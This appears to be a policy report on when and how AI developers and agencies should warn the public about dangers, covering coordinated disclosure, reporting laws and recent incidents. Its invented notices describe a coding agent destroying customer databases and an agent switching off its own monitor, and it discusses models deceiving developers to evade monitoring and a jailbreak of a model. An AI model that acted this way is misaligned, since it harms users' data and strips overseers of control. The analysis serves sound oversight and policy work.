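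The evidence suggests that what a warning recommends matters more than its tone. *Risk messaging style and its effect on public preparedness for earthquakes* (Levy and Bodas, 2024) compared frightening messages with encouraging ones in a representative sample of Israeli adults. People reported being better prepared as the study went on, but the style of the message made no measurable difference. A company therefore has little to gain from making a warning more frightening than the facts justify.

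### A vague AI warning, rewritten

None of these experiments involved a warning about AI, so applying them to one takes some guesswork. Here is the kind of notice that a cautious legal department might approve (both versions are invented):

> We know of a higher risk in some agentic workflows. As a precaution, we encourage customers to stay alert. We expect most users to be unaffected.

A customer can't tell from this what might happen, when, or what being vigilant would involve. With the figures from the coding-agent example, the developer could write:

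> We expect our coding agent to be more likely than usual to delete customers' databases from 15:00 UTC on Monday 7 December until 15:00 UTC on Monday 14 December. If you run the agent about 200 times a week, your chance of losing data is normally about 1 in 1,000 a week. This week it is about 5 in 1,000, so about 995 in 1,000 customers like you should lose nothing. We based this estimate on 10 million earlier runs, in which the agent destroyed data 50 times. The true figure for this week could be anywhere from 2 to 10 in 1,000. The agent is using stray credentials ten times as often as usual, and we do not yet know why. You do not need to stop using the agent, but we recommend that today you make a backup it cannot reach, remove access tokens you no longer need, and require a person's approval before it deletes anything. We will post an update at 15:00 UTC on Wednesday 9 December, even if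 we have learned nothing new.

Both probabilities are out of 1,000, so readers can compare them without arithmetic. "5 in 1,000" could also be written as "1 in 200", but some readers would then take it for a smaller risk than "1 in 1,000" because 200 is less than 1,000.

The notice also has to make clear whether the danger affects customers separately or all at once. If 10,000 customers use the agent this much, about 10 of them lose data in an ordinary week and about 46 will this week. The developer can then be almost certain that some customers will lose data, although each one will probably be fine. A flaw in widely used software is more like an earthquake, because there may be a 1 in 200 chance that attackers hit thousands of customers together, and otherwise they hit nobody. Writing "1 in 200 customers will be affected" about such a flaw would be wrong and would make a possible catastrophe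 sound like a routine loss.

### When nobody can defend a number

Often the developer will have no 10 million runs to count. It may have a few engineers' estimates, and then it can publish the range and say that it is untested judgement. If even the engineers can't agree on a range, an invented percentage would give false confidence, and "low risk" would amount to reassurance without evidence. But the developer can still report what it has counted, what it has not checked, and what customers should do in the meantime:

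> In 3 of 60 tests this week, our new agent switched off the program that monitors it. The previous version never did this in 400 tests. No customer has reported it, but we have checked only a tenth of customers' logs. We cannot yet say how likely it is to happen to you, or to cause damage if it does. Please remove the agent's permission to change monitoring settings, which takes about ten minutes. We have done the same on our own systems. We will finish checking the logs and report what we find by 17:00 UTC on Friday 11 December.

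The sentence about customers' reports would be misleading without the one about unchecked logs. Readers could easily take "no customer has reported it" to mean that it hasn't happened, even though nobody has checked the logs.

To recommend this precaution, the developer only has to judge whether the probability of harm is above the action threshold. If the precaution takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, costing $20, and would prevent a $100,000 loss, the threshold is 1 in 5,000. The developer may be fairly sure that the probability is above that without knowing whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. That estimate would be too rough to justify recommending a shutdown.

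Customers can also judge the danger by what the company does with its own systems. If it has stopped its own staff from using the agent, it evidently thinks the danger is high enough to justify that, even if its spokesperson says it has no figures. The company should tell customers about the decision and the reasons for it.

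## When a warning could help an attacker

An earthquake forecast doesn't change the probability of an earthquake, but someone planning to misuse an AI system can read a warning and change their plans. The warning might deter them if it shows that defenders are already making repairs. But they might also learn from it that an attack is possible and roughly where to look, or decide to attack before the repairs are finished.

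In the earlier hypothetical example of a software flaw, a warning would do more harm than good if it raised the probability of an attack by even a small amount. The chance of a mass attack that week was 0.5%, and an attack would do $50 billion of damage. An urgent notice would cost $20 million and, if an attack happened, prevent $10 billion of the damage.

expected loss without the notice = 0.5% × $50 billion = $250 million

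expected loss with the notice = 0.5% × $40 billion + $20 million = $220 million

The notice saves $30 million if attackers ignore it. If it raises the chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.575%, the saving disappears, and any larger rise makes the notice harmful. Nobody could measure so small a change, particularly when the original 0.5% might be wrong by a factor of ten. Security researchers usually avoid having to estimate the change by getting as much as possible fixed before attackers hear anything.

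### Private report, repair, deadline, publication

This practice is called *coordinated disclosure*, and it normally has four steps.

1. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. If the flaw affects many companies, or the maintainer doesn't reply, the finder can go through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The maintainer confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a fix. Sometimes it gives the fix early to firms that run the software for many customers.
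3. The finder sets a date for publication, whether or not the fix is ready. The CERT Coordination Center has traditionally allowed 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, 90 days. Project Zero allows only a week if attackers are already using the flaw.
4. The maintainer publishes the fix with a notice. The finder often holds back the technical details until more people have installed it.

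People disagree most about the deadline. If the date passes without a fix, publishing the flaw exposes users who can't protect themselves. But without a deadline, a company that finds the repair expensive can postpone it indefinitely, leaving its users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The deadline also limits how long a company can use security as an excuse for hiding an embarrassing fault.

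Users are still at risk after a fix is published, because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Users then have to install the fix before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

In 2024, policy researchers proposed extending the practice to dangerous AI capabilities. A developer that found such a capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defences, giving them as much time as possible before the public heard. In one example, a developer discovers before release that its model is very good at breaking into computers, and works with the government to use that ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

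In the proposal's other, harder example, an openly available biological design tool becomes much better at designing pathogens. Governments can only follow its progress and build up countermeasures gradually. No maintainer can issue a fix for human vulnerability to disease, so nobody knows what deadline to set. Experts interviewed for the proposal also complained that definitions of a dangerous capability are vague. Because of this, companies afraid of liability might report everything, and the coordinator would have to search for the few reports that matter.

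### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. Nobody has built one that large, but organisations have begun moving to *post-quantum* encryption, which is designed to withstand one.

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by its unreleased AI, on the mathematics of structures called lattices, which underlies some of these new methods. It had first shown the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The outsiders judged the attack impractical. Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that using it would take a quantum computer noticeably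 larger than the universe.

Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks other countries' codes, issued a more alarming warning. AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use. NSA (2026) called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and advised those who run the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. It did not say which encryption was affected. The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

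Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the call to upgrade (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears*). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, told people not to ignore the warning and said his company had been briefed but could not give all the details (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He advised them to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods behind most web encryption. He later walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*), who did not find the guidelines very clear either.

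On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the affected methods. He said there was no immediate threat, that he did not expect criminals could exploit the discovery, and that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

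Late that afternoon NIST, the American agency that sets civilian encryption standards, published its own statement (NIST, 2026). NIST named no methods either, an omission that Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, complains about in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). The agency expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, told organisations to move to them faster, and promised a stricter timetable for retiring the old ones.

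By then many people were guessing. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell to a two-year low, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*. Shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Some people online feared that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes these fears and attributes the speculation to the lack of detail.

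On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement to ease alarm (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly, and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The companies were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A US official added that bank accounts were not being drained and that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

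### How a danger can be urgent without being imminent

The two American announcements of 2 December, one urgent and one reassuring, are compatible, and the NSA issued the urgent one and signed the reassuring one. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, wrongly took them to mean that the security agencies could not agree.

Replacing encryption takes years, and spies can copy encrypted messages today to read later. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, turned this into a simple test. An organisation is already late if

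years needed to replace the encryption + years the data must stay secret > years until someone can break it

Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption, its records must stay private for ten years, and nobody will be able to break the old encryption for 12 years. Four plus ten is more than 12, so the hospital is already late and should start immediately. Anything it sends under the old encryption in the third or fourth year will become readable before its ten years are up.

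The NSA has more reason to hurry than most. Bellovin points out that some government secrets have to last 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't mind if someone reads his Amazon purchase history in 75 years.

The agencies could have explained this in a few sentences. Instead they used "immediate" once for the action and once for the threat, without saying how many days or years they meant. Their phrase "immediate and widespread" is also more ambiguous than it seems, because it would be true if a few skilled spies could attack a few targets now, and also if everyone would be exposed in five years. Whitehouse's "no immediate threat" was broader, and it is unclear whether he meant to rule out more than the Americans had.

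None of the statements included a probability, a time period or the name of a system, so nobody could check them later as forecasts. They also weren't warnings of imminent harm as this report defines them, because every official who addressed the question denied that the harm was imminent. Much of the public still understood them as warnings of imminent harm.

The companies' plans were more informative than the adjectives. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish replacing their encryption several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. By comparison, a presidential order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. The companies knew what the weaknesses were, so their haste suggests that they consider several years too long to wait but don't expect a disaster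 this month. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they also had reputations to protect and could probably move faster than a government.

### What people could do without the name

In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) writes that some readers took the NSA's text to mean that all cryptography was broken, others that everything was fine, and others that it depended.

The warning gave most people a reason to worry but almost nothing new to do. The practical advice was to install updates, which people should do anyway. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the rest without doing anything.

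Large organisations could do more, even without knowing which method is weak. The NSA told them to list the encryption they use, check whether their suppliers are ready, and stop buying equipment that can't be updated. The same post-quantum standards will eventually replace all the older methods, so knowing the weak one would mainly help organisations decide which systems to replace first.

The organisations in between had the hardest time. A firm with hundreds of old systems and two engineers needs to know where to start. The NSA suggested in its guidance that a strong enough version of RSA could serve as a stopgap, while Prince had told people to assume that RSA was affected. An engineer who trusted both could not tell whether the stopgap was safe. Soghoian fears that this confusion will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems down.

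Withholding the name did not keep experts from guessing it. On the day of the NSA's announcement, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, compared the new guidance with the agency's usual recommendations and narrowed the likely target to a few common methods (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). He may be right, but Garrett notes that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind, so leaving a method off its list doesn't mean that the method is weak.

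A public guess about which method is weak helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker with a powerful AI model can spend a few weeks testing the guess and loses little if it is wrong, but a bank can't justify rebuilding its systems because of a blog post. So once a good guess is circulating, continued official silence mostly deprives defenders of the certainty they need to act. Officials still had some reason not to confirm which method it was, since every capable attacker would then know where to concentrate. Even then, attackers would still be far from knowing how to break the method.

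Keeping the name secret for a while was therefore defensible, but the agencies could have avoided much of the confusion without revealing it or helping an attacker. They could have said on the first day that the discovery was unrelated to Anthropic's lattice paper, a fact the public learned from Britain a day later. They could also have separated the advice for households from the advice for military networks, agreed on the wording with the companies they had briefed, and promised a date by which they would either name the affected methods or explain the delay.

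Openness helped with the lattice research because outside cryptographers could read the papers and explain why nobody needed to panic. The research still caused some alarm, and Valsorda thought it got more attention than it deserved. Anthropic could publish the work at little risk because nobody has the computer needed for the attack. Publishing the other discovery in the same way might have been reckless.

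### The PHP flaws, and a secret that got out

In October 2026, word of flaws in PHP leaked before the public fixes came out on 21 October. The biggest web hosts had already received fixes in private.

Irei reports in the TechTarget postmortem that many people feared attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) adds that nobody had yet reported mass break-ins.

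The decoys are useful evidence because they show that somebody had a working attack within five days of the fixes. Without the decoys, the absence of a disaster could have suggested that nobody did. A website owner who had planned to install the fixes at the end of the month was taking a real risk.

Website owners also knew what to do. PHP had named the affected software and supplied a fix, and owners who couldn't install it quickly could take their sites offline. The announcement helped attackers too, because they could study the repaired code. But the flaw was no longer secret, so a longer silence would mostly have kept owners from learning about it.

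Leaks become more likely as more people are told. Suppose each web host given an early fix has a 1% chance of leaking the secret. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten hosts and about 40% with 50. Whoever manages the disclosure has to weigh the benefit to each additional host's customers against the added risk to the customers of every host that hasn't yet been told.

Even if nobody leaks a secret, someone else may discover it. Two companies found the encryption weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other, and pointed out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If there were a 10% chance each month that another group would find the weaknesses, the chance that nobody had done so would fall to about 53% after six months and 28% after a year. Security agencies might also keep such a discovery quiet in order to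 use it, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that the secret was safe.

### The Helsinki call and the rule against a double standard

On 5 December 1988, a man telephoned the US embassy in Helsinki and said a bomb would destroy a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration passed the threat on to American airlines, and the State Department to some of its embassies. The embassy in Moscow posted it on a staff noticeboard and left people to decide whether to change their travel plans. The government did not tell the general public.

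On 21 December, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The plane had taken off from London, but some passengers had arrived on a connecting flight from Frankfurt.

Investigators concluded that the call had been a hoax and its timing a coincidence. The bombing came 16 days after the call, outside the two weeks the caller had named. But the victims' relatives were angry that some government employees had been able to choose another flight while ordinary passengers had not. That complaint doesn't depend on whether the caller knew anything.

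In 1990 a presidential commission recommended that when the government warns of a threat to aviation, it should as a rule warn everyone. Congress passed a law the same year barring officials from notifying only selected travellers unless the threat applies only to them. The State Department adopted a similar "no double standard" policy for security threats abroad. If it warns its staff about a danger that also threatens other Americans, it should generally give those Americans the same or similar information.

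Because the rule makes officials warn either everyone or nobody, they may warn nobody, and embassy staff would then lose a warning without anyone else gaining one. Publishing every threat would also let anyone empty an airliner by phoning in a false one. The 1990 law therefore tells officials to consider how specific and credible a threat is, whether they can counter it, and whether passengers could do anything to reduce their own risk. An AI company that publishes advisories would face similar hoaxes, for example from someone who bets against its shares and then fakes signs of an attack.

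Coordinated disclosure tells some people weeks or months before others, which seems to break the rule every time, but early notice is much easier to justify when the recipients use it to protect other people. An embassy employee who changed flights protected only himself, and another passenger could have taken his seat. A web host that installs an early fix protects all its customers, including those who have never heard of PHP.

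But recipients can do both. Companies briefed on the encryption weaknesses could protect their customers, but anyone who knew the announcement was coming could also have sold bitcoin before the price fell, whether or not anyone did. Tsai quotes a report that four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the currency's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to safer addresses within hours of the government's warning. If the owners were reacting to the news, they acted on public information. If they had instead heard from a friend at one of the briefed companies, they would have been in the same position as the embassy staff. Early recipients should therefore have to promise not to trade on the information and not to protect their own assets before their customers'.

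Small web hosts were treated less fairly because they received the PHP fixes only when attackers did. The coordinator can reduce such unfairness by releasing the public fixes as soon after the private ones as the repair allows.

Giving a government early notice poses another problem, because some agencies exploit flaws as well as fix them. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal the flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts it even covers weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software, for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this. Nobody without access to classified information can tell whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the AI companies found. A developer that reports a danger to an intelligence agency should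 therefore also tell someone whose only job is defence.

### When to go public, and in what order

In the invented software example, a public notice becomes much safer once defenders have had time to act. Suppose private repairs at the largest hosts reduce the damage from a mass attack from $50 billion to $20 billion, and a tested fix now exists, so a public notice would avert half of the remaining damage. Without the notice, the expected loss is 0.5% × $20 billion, or $100 million. With it, the chance of a successful attack would have to rise to 0.8% before the notice did more harm than good.

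0.8% × $10 billion + $20 million = $100 million

Before the repairs, the limit was 0.575%. The developer can now afford to be much less certain about how attackers will react.

Silence keeps the chance of a mass attack at 0.5% only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If a leak has raised the chance to 2% and no repairs have been made, the notice would reduce the expected loss from $1 billion to $820 million. It should go out at once, even if the fix is incomplete, as long as users can do something in the meantime, such as turning off a feature. Signs of a leak include attacks on decoy servers, hints on public forums and a second researcher reporting the same flaw.

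The developer can also warn people before any repair or leak if people can protect themselves without details that would help an attacker. For example, advising businesses to make a backup today that is not connected to their network helps protect them against many kinds of attack and reveals almost nothing about any of them. But if the only useful precaution is to turn off one particular feature, the advice points to the flaw, and the developer may do better to wait for the fix.

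These conditions suggest an order in which to tell people:

1. Tell those who can remove the danger, such as the maintainer of the software or the developer of the AI model.
2. Tell those who can protect many others at once, such as web hosts, cloud companies and defensive government agencies. Give them a publication date, and require them not to profit from the information.
3. Tell everyone else at the same time, with the name of the affected system, the probability if there is one, and a precaution.
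4. Publish the technical details after most systems have been repaired, so that outsiders can check the claims and learn from them.

After a leak, everyone still waiting should move straight to the third step. But the leak doesn't justify publishing the technical details early, because if it was only partial, most attackers may still not have them.

The order matters less for accidental failures. A developer whose coding agent deletes databases by mistake can usually warn all its customers immediately, because few people would gain from causing more deletions. The developer should still check whether someone could trigger the fault on purpose.

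Biological misuse is the hardest case to fit into this order. If a developer finds that its model gives real help with making a pathogen, it can restrict the model and privately alert health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA. Most people could do nothing with a public warning that week, but an attacker would learn which model to try. That is a good reason to withhold the model's name until the restrictions are in place. However, the restrictions may never be perfect, and a company could go on citing the danger for years. An independent body with access to the evidence could set a date for reviewing the secrecy and announce that a review is due.

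## Who must be told under present law and company rules

Until such a body exists, a company that finds a danger mostly decides for itself whom to tell. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to officials. Most of these duties begin only after someone has suffered harm, and none requires a company or agency to warn the public that harm has become more likely.

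### What developers must report, and how fast

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In late January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, though the number has probably grown as companies have trained larger models.

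A frontier developer has to report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

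A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The 24-hour rule applies only to threats that come from a critical safety incident, although CalMatters (2025) summarises it as covering any risk that a company believes to be an imminent threat. The theft of a model's weights doesn't count as such an incident if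 nobody has been harmed yet, even if the developer expects the thieves to attack a hospital next week.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge both state laws, because a presidential order directs agencies to contest state rules that burden AI companies.

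The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets deadlines of two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

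| Rule | Must harm have happened? | Usual deadline | Shortest deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Yes, except for deception | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services, or police if urgent |
| New York (from 2027) | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours | 24 hours | Department of Financial Services, or police if urgent |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Mostly | No fixed number of days | None | EU AI Office and national authorities |
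| EU Code of Practice | Mostly, but not for stolen weights | 15 days | 2 days | EU AI Office and national authorities |

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If one of these systems endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must tell national authorities, even before any harm occurs. This duty is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a forecast, but it would not normally cover a general coding agent.

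### What happens to a report

In California and New York, the reports are exempt from public-records laws. Officials may share them with other parts of government, but they only have to send the governor and legislature an annual summary without names, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Some secrecy makes sense, since a report could help an attacker find weaknesses. But the laws don't require officials to decide whether the public needs a warning, or to explain why they haven't given one.

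Both states bar a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A spokesperson who announced "no danger" without asking the engineers might be sincere, but would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. The L'Aquila judges took a similar view of De Bernardinis. Silence breaks neither state's rule unless there is an incident to report.

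The fines are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. It applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeated violation. In the earlier invented example of a software flaw, sending a notice would have cost the developer $10 million in lost sales. A company that cared only about money would pay the fine, though it might worry more about the harm to its reputation if the violation came out.

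### Why most early signs trigger nothing

These state laws would not have required a report when an agent deleted the PocketOS database, because the deletion injured nobody and destroyed property worth far less than $1 billion. They don't appear to cover the encryption weaknesses of December 2026 either, because discovering a weakness is not an incident, but Anthropic and OpenAI still reported them.

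An agent that switches off its own monitor, as in the second invented notice, is harder to classify. The developer might have to report it as deception if it happened during ordinary work, but the exemption would apply if it happened in tests the developer had designed to tempt the agent. The exemption keeps companies that test their models thoroughly from having to file more reports than companies that don't, but tests are also where a developer is likely to see the first sign of trouble.

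Large developers have one duty that applies before any harm occurs. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. These summaries could help officials estimate the background probability, but a two-week danger could begin and end between them.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined what such rules would miss. They designed eight questions, asked in sequence, to decide whether an incident needs an international response, and applied them to ten incidents. The questions include whether AI helped cause the incident, whether earlier incidents had the same root cause, how severe the harm was and whether it crossed borders. Some events, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, go straight to the highest level even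 if nobody has been harmed.

Five incidents reached the highest level, "escalate", including a cyber-espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent. Two reached the middle level, "alert". In one of them, researchers obtained about 1.5 million access tokens from an exposed database in under three minutes. The other three were rated "discard". One of these, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, got that rating because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

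Under both California's law and the AI Act, developers mostly don't have to report an incident until it has caused harm. A developer may see a model explain how to make a pathogen, but it can't see what the user does afterwards, so it may never learn of the harm that would require a report. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

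California's reporting duty is even narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They quote a definition under which stolen weights count if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, but it comes from the part of the law that protects employees. The definition for reporting leaves out property damage.

The ten cases don't show how accurate the eight questions are, because Gomez and colleagues both wrote and answered the questions, and there was no independent list of correct answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. But anyone can check their point about confirmed harm by reading the laws.

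Gomez and colleagues also propose a trigger that doesn't depend on a single event. Banks track fraud losses and raise an alarm when they exceed a set limit. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have to report a sudden rise in that share. The invented advisory for the coding agent used the same kind of trigger, set at ten times the usual rate of stray credentials. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies would first have to agree on what to count, because otherwise each developer would define normal for itself.

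### What companies have promised

Companies could promise more in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them for breaking it, so the state could enforce a promise to warn people once a company included it.

The companies made modest promises in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind said it would "aim" to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. OpenAI promised to publish test results for its models, and to tell the public if it relaxed its safeguards because a competitor had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

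These commitments mostly concern what a model can do. None included a deadline for telling the public that a particular harm had become more likely in the coming days.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

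In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", so it made no referral. 1News (2026) reports the threshold for referral as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

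According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Israel National News, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and some OpenAI employees urged the company to notify the Canadian authorities. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the province's allegation, which no court has tested, that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused.

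After the shooting, employees contacted the RCMP. Once the attacker's name became public, they found a second ChatGPT account, which the company's system for catching banned users had missed.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its criteria several months before her letter. The criteria now allow for users who may be about to commit violence but never mention a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

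Outsiders can't judge whether the original decision was reasonable because they haven't seen the conversations, which OpenAI refused to give to the province. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has also asked a court to review an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case.

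### When to call the police about a user

The attack came eight months after June 2025, so even a perfect forecaster would have said that month that no attack was imminent. OpenAI's old threshold was therefore unsuited to the decision. Imminence matters for precautions that people can keep up only briefly, such as sleeping in their clothes. But a referral to the police can be worthwhile even if the attack is months away, if they can still help prevent it.

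The cost-loss rule roughly indicates a better threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a police inquiry costs $5,000, including the burden on the person investigated. Suppose also that an attack would kill eight people and that an early inquiry would prevent one such attack in four. At the $1 million per life used in the L'Aquila studies, each attack would be a loss of $8 million.

threshold = $5,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.25%

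By this calculation, a referral would be justified even if 399 out of 400 of the people referred would never have hurt anyone.

But a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily exceed that rate of false alarms. Suppose that 5,000 users a year write something violent enough to trigger the automated system, and one of them later carries out an attack. Each flagged user then has, on average, a 0.02% chance of carrying out an attack. For referrals to be worthwhile, the human reviewers would have to pick out a group at least 12.5 times as likely to attack as the average flagged user. Nobody has published evidence on whether they can. The $5,000 figure may also be too low, because a visit from armed police can go badly wrong, and people who fear one may stop telling anybody about violent thoughts.

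British Columbia argues that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That may be right, but proving it would require knowing what the police would have done in 2025 and whether that would still have made a difference eight months later. Italian judges faced the same difficulty when they asked who would have stayed outdoors in L'Aquila.

The new laws would not have settled whether OpenAI should have called the police. California's was not yet in force in June 2025, and eight deaths are well below its threshold of 50. Gomez and colleagues included the case among their ten and classified it as "discard", because ChatGPT was a way of detecting the danger and, as far as they knew, not a cause of it. That classification means only that the case needed no international response, not that OpenAI was right to keep it from the police.

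### Whether a company or an agency should speak

Plaintiffs suing over the shooting also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. Whoever made the decision, OpenAI judged the danger itself, and a referral could have embarrassed the company.

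Gomez and colleagues think this conflict is common. They write that for most kinds of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the early signs, and the developer has the least reason to report them. They see this as a reason to make reporting compulsory.

A company can also gain by alarming people. Saying that its model is dangerously good at hacking tells customers that the model is good at programming, and may persuade politicians to adopt rules that smaller competitors can't afford. A frightening statement from a developer might be a sincere warning, an advertisement, or both, so one can't simply treat everything a company says about danger as an understatement.

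*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over access to two AI models. Anthropic had decided that its model Mythos 5 was too good at hacking for general release and had given controlled access to defenders. On 12 June 2026 the government forced the company to take down both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Anthropic objected that the government was reacting to a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the safeguards, that worked only in limited circumstances. Access resumed on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement.

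Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks the episode badly damaged trust. She says the government and the company had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along, and she calls the government's use of its power "seemingly punitive and arbitrary". If she is right, an agency's warning could also reflect a quarrel with a company. Politicians may also want calm, as Bertolaso did in L'Aquila.

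Splitting the task would help. The developer would report the evidence, people whose jobs depend on neither the company nor the minister would estimate the danger, and an agency would publish the advisory. The Commission's recommendation of independent expert review supports the second step. The developer should still be free to warn its own customers at once, because a warning that has to wait for an official estimate might come too late to help.

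### Proposals for getting the evidence out earlier

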